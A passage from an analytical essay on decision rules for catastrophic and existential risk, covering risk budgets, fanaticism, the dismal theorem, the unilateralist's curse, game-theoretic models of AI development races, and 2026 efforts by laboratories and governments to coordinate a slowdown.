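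*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes other problems with putting a ceiling on the total value of the universe. With a ceiling, the value of helping people here depends on what has happened in distant galaxies. If enough good things happened there long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value.

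They also imagine a utopia whose historians can't rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. Its people can either benefit everyone alive if the official history is true, or benefit a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. A ceiling can favour the second option, because under the official history the world is already so close to the limit that nothing anyone does makes much difference. So even with a ceiling, people can still end up betting on very unlikely possibilities.

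### A limit on the chance of ruin

Many people favor a rule that nobody may risk ruin, whatever the benefits, but taken literally it would forbid practically every action. Absolute moral rules, such as a ban on killing innocent people, have the same problem. If such a rule applies only when a violation is certain, it forbids almost nothing. The obvious compromise is a threshold, such as a ban on actions with more than a 1% chance of ruin.

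*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a problem for thresholds. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. In the example, killing him is wrong if he is innocent and permissible if he is doing it on purpose. If the chance that he is innocent is just under the threshold, shooting him is allowed. If two such skiers threaten two groups, shooting each is allowed, but shooting both is forbidden because the chance that at least one is innocent is above the threshold.

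A 1% limit on each action's risk of ruin does not limit the total risk. A hundred actions that each carry a 0.9% risk would all be allowed, and together they have a 60% chance of ending civilization. A developer could also get a project with a 5% risk approved by dividing it into six parts. A rule that ignores very small risks has the same defect.

The natural fix is a budget for total risk, like the insurer's, but a budget needs a starting date. Suppose a civilization allows itself a 5% risk, uses 4%, and survives. If it has only 1% left, it must refuse gambles that an otherwise identical civilization that had taken less risk could accept. If survival restores the full 5%, it can keep using up the budget until a gamble ruins it. It could instead commit in advance to 2.5% for this century, 1.25% for the next, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But each generation that survives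 will be tempted to restart the schedule, because past risks can no longer hurt it.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains why a fully satisfying rule is hard to find. If enough benefit can outweigh a small risk of violating a duty, it seems that a larger benefit should outweigh a larger risk. Barrington finds that none of the four leading theories meets all five conditions that such a rule should satisfy, and proposes a fifth theory, which filters out some actions before comparing the benefits of the rest. For institutions, though, a simple limit may still be the best available rule, because it gives laboratories no reason to exaggerate the benefits they hope for.

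### Tiny chances of enormous value

The double-or-nothing game ends with a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and philosophers disagree about whether such a chance can be worth more than a certain good. In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every exchange looks excellent. The person accepts 50,000 of them and ends up with a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

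They prove that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- It is *reckless*, meaning that it gives up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of something sufficiently large.
- It is *timid*, meaning that at some point it refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a prize of any size.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

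Plain expected value is reckless, as long as value has no upper limit. A ceiling on value makes it timid.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends the reckless answer, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism. His main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of eventually making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition favours the malaria charity.

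But he gives reasons to distrust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. He also answers the objection that each person lives only once and makes too few decisions for long shots to succeed. So many people make moral decisions that some long shots would succeed if everyone followed expected value. This reply doesn't work for gambles with extinction, because the first loss would leave no one to take the other gambles.

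Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness has serious problems too. Suppose a lottery gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Whatever prize the ticket wins, its owner would rather have a new ticket, so the lottery is better than every result it can produce. A reckless person will also give up any finite good for any chance, however small, of an infinite one.

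*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism to include the claim that, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of a much greater disaster is even worse. A fanatic might therefore sacrifice a great deal to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction.

AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI are 5% to 10%, which even someone who ignored every risk below one in a thousand would have to take seriously. Critics sometimes overlook this and dismiss worries about AI as an obsession with tiny probabilities. The dispute over fanaticism matters more to a donor or researcher whose own work might change the risk by only a billionth.

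### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion, which he called a dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Limited data leave scientists unsure how likely extreme warming is, so the estimated probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its severity increases. Worse disasters also leave people poorer, so an extra dollar is worth more to them. If the dollar's value to them rises faster than the probability falls, the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is infinite.

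For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of its normal level and, more generally, a 1%/n⁴ chance that it falls to 1/10^n of that level. If γ is 2, dividing consumption by ten makes an extra dollar worth 100 times as much. Each further step makes the disaster somewhat less likely but the dollar 100 times as valuable. People who consider only disasters down to a hundredth of normal consumption should pay about $8 today for a guaranteed dollar in that uncertain future. Including disasters down to a thousandth raises this to about $130, and down to a ten-thousandth, to about $4,000. If there is no lowest level, the amount is infinite.

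William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem depends on the value of an extra dollar rising without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, that assumption implies that society should spend almost everything it has to guard against a tiny chance of a killer asteroid. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if this value has a ceiling, very unlikely extremes need not justify more spending than ordinary uncertainty does. The infinite value also applies only to the first guaranteed savings. If people had a reserve that kept consumption above a hundredth of normal in every disaster, another dollar would never be worth more than 10,000 times its present value.

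These replies defeat the idea of infinite willingness to pay, but they leave a practical problem. In the example, moving the cutoff from a hundredth to a ten-thousandth raises the answer 500-fold, and nobody can determine from data where the cutoff belongs. Extinction raises a similar problem, because if people assign a finite value to the loss, the right amount to spend on preventing it depends heavily on that value.

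### How much expected value already counts extinction

If future people count, expected value favors caution about extinction, although the arguments against it can make it sound careless. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives in the part of the universe humanity can reach. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, but Bostrom argues that utilitarians should maximize safety rather than speed, where safety means the probability that humanity eventually colonizes that region.

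Suppose a civilization that survives will last a billion years, and every year is equally valuable. A year's delay loses a billionth of the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the future, which is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. On this view, a laboratory should accept a ten-year pause that lowers the risk by even a millionth, as long as the pause creates no other danger.

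Someone who maximizes expected value and someone who keeps to a risk budget may choose the same projects. If every project carries a 1% risk of ruin, someone with a 5% budget picks the five most valuable. If the fifth would add 2% to the value of the future and the sixth only 0.5%, maximizing expected value also means accepting the fifth and rejecting the sixth, since 2% is more than the 1% risk and 0.5% is less. A budget therefore implies a minimum gain that justifies a given risk of ruin, even if the people who set the budget would never state one.

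Both rules favour building a protective technology whose own dangers are smaller than the ones it removes, and both reject a hurried launch when a short delay would make it much safer. People who follow expected value can therefore accept much of the case for caution about AI, as long as they care about future generations and think that caution would lower the total risk.

### Where the rules disagree

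Maximizing expected value conflicts most clearly with a fixed risk limit when the prize is very large and nobody can reduce the risk further. Suppose superintelligence would make humanity's future 1,000 times as valuable. Launching it would then have a higher expected value than never launching it, at any risk below 99.9%. While research is still lowering the risk, both expected value and a 5% limit favor waiting. But if research can't get the risk below 20%, the limit rules out ever launching, even though launching has the higher expected value. Sticking to the limit would mean giving up nearly everything humanity could achieve, and other dangers would presumably end humanity one day anyway. Launching, however, would carry a one-in-five chance of killing everyone alive, most of whom never agreed to the risk.

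Expected value can conflict with a limit on the risk of ruin when gambles are repeated, even if each prize is modest. Suppose every new discovery carries a 1% risk of ruin and makes the future 2% more valuable. Each one is worth making by expected value, since 0.99 × 1.02 is about 1.01. After 300 discoveries, the expected value of the future is about 19 times what it was at the start, but the chance of having avoided ruin is only 5%. A 5% limit on the total risk would allow only five discoveries. This example is closer than the coin game to the choice a research community faces, but its expected value also depends more on the doubtful assumption that the prizes keep growing in proportion to everything gained so far.

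The rules can also disagree when nobody can estimate the probability of ruin. Suppose a technology would add 10% to the value of the future, and its risk of ruin is 0.1% under one theory and 50% under another. To calculate expected value, we average the two risks, weighted by how plausible each theory seems. Adopting the technology raises expected value if that average is below about 9%, which requires giving the pessimistic theory a weight of less than 18%. So under this rule, someone who gives it 15% should go ahead and someone who gives it 20% should refuse, although neither can show that their weight is better.

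A risk limit doesn't avoid this problem, because people still need a probability to compare with the limit. If they use the average across theories, the result depends on the same guess. If they use the worst theory they find credible, the most pessimistic expert they believe can block the research alone. The precautionary principle follows this second approach and requires developers to prove that a technology is safe. That is easier to defend when waiting for proof does little harm than when it exposes people to a danger they understand just as poorly.

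## Can anyone control the order and the pace?

Somebody has to set a risk budget, a launch date or a speed limit. Thousands of laboratories, companies and governments make discoveries, and each decides mainly about its own work. In most of the arguments so far, however, "a civilization" picks the order and pace of research much as one person would.

### Ruin by many small decisions

*The problem of collective ruin* (Rozendal, 2020) extends the gambler's ruin to groups. Individuals who each maximize expected value from their own position may accept small risks of existential catastrophe, and these risks add up across the group.

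Suppose 500 research groups each have a project that would make the group 1% better off but carries a 0.2% risk of ending civilization. By expected value, each group should go ahead, since 0.998 × 1.01 is more than 1. If all 500 go ahead, the chance of ruin is 63%, and each group's expected value falls to 37% of what it had. A group that refuses on its own gives up its 1% gain and lowers the total risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

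Rozendal compares this to a tragedy of the commons and advises against any action that might raise existential risk, unless it has obvious benefits that outweigh the danger. The advice is sensible, but each of the 500 groups probably thinks its own project has obvious benefits.

### The unilateralist's curse

Groups can go wrong in a similar way even when nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each estimates its value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is really harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

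1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten laboratories have made the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one releases it. Although each laboratory is usually right, the most optimistic one decides for all ten. To bring the chance of release down to 5%, each would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

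Requiring laboratories to agree greatly reduces the chance of a mistaken release. It falls to about 9% if at least two must approve, and to about 3 in a million if six of the ten must. But these figures assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same calculation, any error in it misleads them all, as happened to the physicists before Castle Bravo, and the risk is 5% however many must approve.

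Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can do this without consulting each other, just as careful bidders at an auction bid below their own estimates because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the most. In one example, the value of an action and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead on any positive estimate, but if four people can, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1.

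The curse can also prevent restraint. If ten countries must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, since mavericks started much of what people now call progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were perhaps too deferential for other reasons. History is also a poor guide to discoveries that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record one that did.

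### Racing against rivals

Laboratories also compete, which gives them a reason to take risks they recognize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

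Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth se on average. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety.

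These are the chances of disaster when μ is 2, so that differences in capability can matter twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

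Information raises the risk in this model because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it sets its safety level, s, at 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

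*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can keep adjusting their speed while safety improves at a steady rate. The danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, but each further step adds no more danger than the one before. Firms that are level with each other can both pause while capability's lead over safety is small, but they race once it is large. This suggests making agreements before safety has fallen far behind.

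According to Gan, secrecy makes pauses harder to sustain in this model, although it lowers the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas a firm that pauses only if its rival does needs to see what the rival is doing. Real laboratories can respond to each other, so the newer result seems the better guide.

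### When winning isn't worth it

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts more into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a critical market size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

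A simple example with two firms and invented numbers shows how this happens. Building AGI safely is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firm, and a catastrophe costs each of them 300, whoever causes it. If both race, they are equally likely to win. Each entry is one firm's expected payoff:

| Risk of catastrophe | Both race | It races alone | Only its rival races | Neither races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
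| 10% | 15 | 60 | −30 | 0 |
| 20% | −20 | 20 | −60 | 0 |
| 30% | −55 | −20 | −90 | 0 |

If its rival races, a firm always does better by racing too. At a risk of 10%, both firms gain from the race. At 20%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers to race whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. At 30%, winning isn't worth the risk, so a firm would stay out if it were sure its rival would too.

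An agreement at 20% needs penalties, since each firm would gain by breaking it. At 30% it needs only assurance, which is easier to provide. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also rejects the usual description of the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that countries would face a prisoner's dilemma if the advocates of racing were right about the payoffs, but argues that these advocates overrate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

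A larger catastrophe wouldn't stop the race in this example. Once its rival is racing, a firm faces the same expected loss whether or not it races too, so only the prize affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions under which firms deploy AI at a negative expected value the "suicide region", and contrasts them with nuclear deterrence, which relies on the fear of shared destruction. The paper's proposed remedies include private liability, a cost borne by the firm that deploys an unsafe system. Nobody could collect damages after extinction, so the firm would have to pay in advance, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

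Limiting computing power may help less than it seems. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms have enough to pursue both speed and safety. The researchers also find that one firm's credible commitment to caution can lead its rivals to slow down.

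### Private prizes and shared danger

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much such a commitment would achieve. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize in the 18-month scenario that carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

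A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. A common rule that served all three laboratories' joint interests would require only r, which is 0.25%.

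Each laboratory ignores the harm that its own speed might do to the other two, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the difference. Each also hopes to win the prize instead of the others, which adds another 7.5 points. This hope is worth nothing to the three as a group, because one of them will win the prize however fast they work.

| | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
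| Four or five racing laboratories | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three adopts the common rule's pace, the other two still devote 35% of their computing power to capability research, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three.

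Gan's estimate for the prize rests on the assumption that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, from which Gan works out how strong the competition must be. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the prize accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main scenario (averaging over two ways of calculating it). The common rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. Gan leaves out what laboratories earn from customers along the way, which could change both speeds.

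Publishing all capability research at once would also end this race, because nobody could get ahead. But foreign rivals could read it too, and the knowledge could never be withdrawn.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan calculates that if every laboratory raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the laboratories would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall only to 54%. If they also followed a common rule, the risk would be 4%.

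### How long can an agreement last?

A government could impose a common rule on its own companies, but it would still have to worry about other countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops alone, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. This takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that contribution disappears as the gap closes.

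If both countries race, the global chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. The follower's cooperation therefore adds little in the first year, but it lets the leader pause for longer without being overtaken. A 24-month pause by both countries lowers the chance to 7%.

These figures assume the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to prevent catastrophes elsewhere. Nearly all the benefit of the longer pause depends on this assumption. If each country's project instead stays dangerous until it is complete, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk.

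A national rule can even backfire. In one of Gan's cases, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, so the unrestricted follower catches up at the most dangerous stage.

A mutual pause has a different weakness, because either side can cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught in time. If inspectors do catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts, the race resumes, and the cheater's payoff falls to 1. Cheating therefore has no advantage when 3.2(1 − q) + q ≤ 2.5, where q is the chance of being caught in time, so q must be at least 32%.

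Inspectors have less time to catch a cheat as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing. A secret programme would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspections must therefore become more intensive to keep the chance of detection at 32%. After 18.9 months, the time available falls below 6.9 months, and the inspections cost more than the 1.5 that each country gains from the agreement.

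The agreement can last until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but it can't start if they cost twice as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which rules out an agreement at the baseline cost. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, much longer than any of these limits. For a pause that long to last, inspections would have to become far cheaper, or the agreement would have to stop computing power from growing.

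The payoffs in this example are invented, and the dates are sensitive to them. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk for a race, the leader would at first rather let a cheat win than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research eventually lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The claim that growing computing power tends to weaken an agreement over time is much better supported than any particular date.

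### The attempts of 2026

Leaders of the laboratories have described the same trap. In July 2026, senior employees of several companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

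Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, making subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but in Gan's model such restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule does.

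The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that private agreements between powerful companies shouldn't control AI safety. This worry is reasonable because companies could use safety as an excuse to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Gan thinks competition policy can distinguish rules about safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

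A government could remove the legal doubt by setting the rule itself, but Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected calls for regulation. Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's Altman said the work did not need to wait for one.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call of 9 November. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms, warnings about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French group CeSIA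 said the agreement lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Any limit on the pace of frontier research would need at least the two countries to take part, so the Call could improve safety practices but couldn't set such a limit. Less than a month later, eight European groups met in Paris and agreed to work together to "win the AI race" (Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026)).

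### Has restraint ever worked?

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on AI safety seemed "fanciful". Some go further and say that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built, as Bostrom's completion conjecture suggests. Past attempts at restraint only partly support this view.

In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues write that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced safety guidelines. The research then went ahead, so the moratorium changed the order by putting the guidelines first. But it lasted well under a year, in a small field with little money at stake.

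Rival governments have also agreed to limit themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Gan notes that these agreements relied on terms the parties could check. For AI, inspectors could count chips and visit data centres, but a new algorithm is much easier to hide than either.

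Secrecy has a mixed record. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. The design of the hydrogen bomb stayed secret until the late 1970s, when staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it.

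A delay of a few years is enough to change the order if the protective technology arrives in the meantime. People don't need to suppress a discovery forever, and none of these cases shows that they can.

A protective technology needs only one willing funder, so having many potential funders helps. Holding back a dangerous discovery gets harder as more people become able to make it. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one does so rises from 40% with ten laboratories to 92% with 50. The development of the most advanced AI is therefore probably easier to control now, while only a few companies can afford it, than it will be once the cost has fallen.
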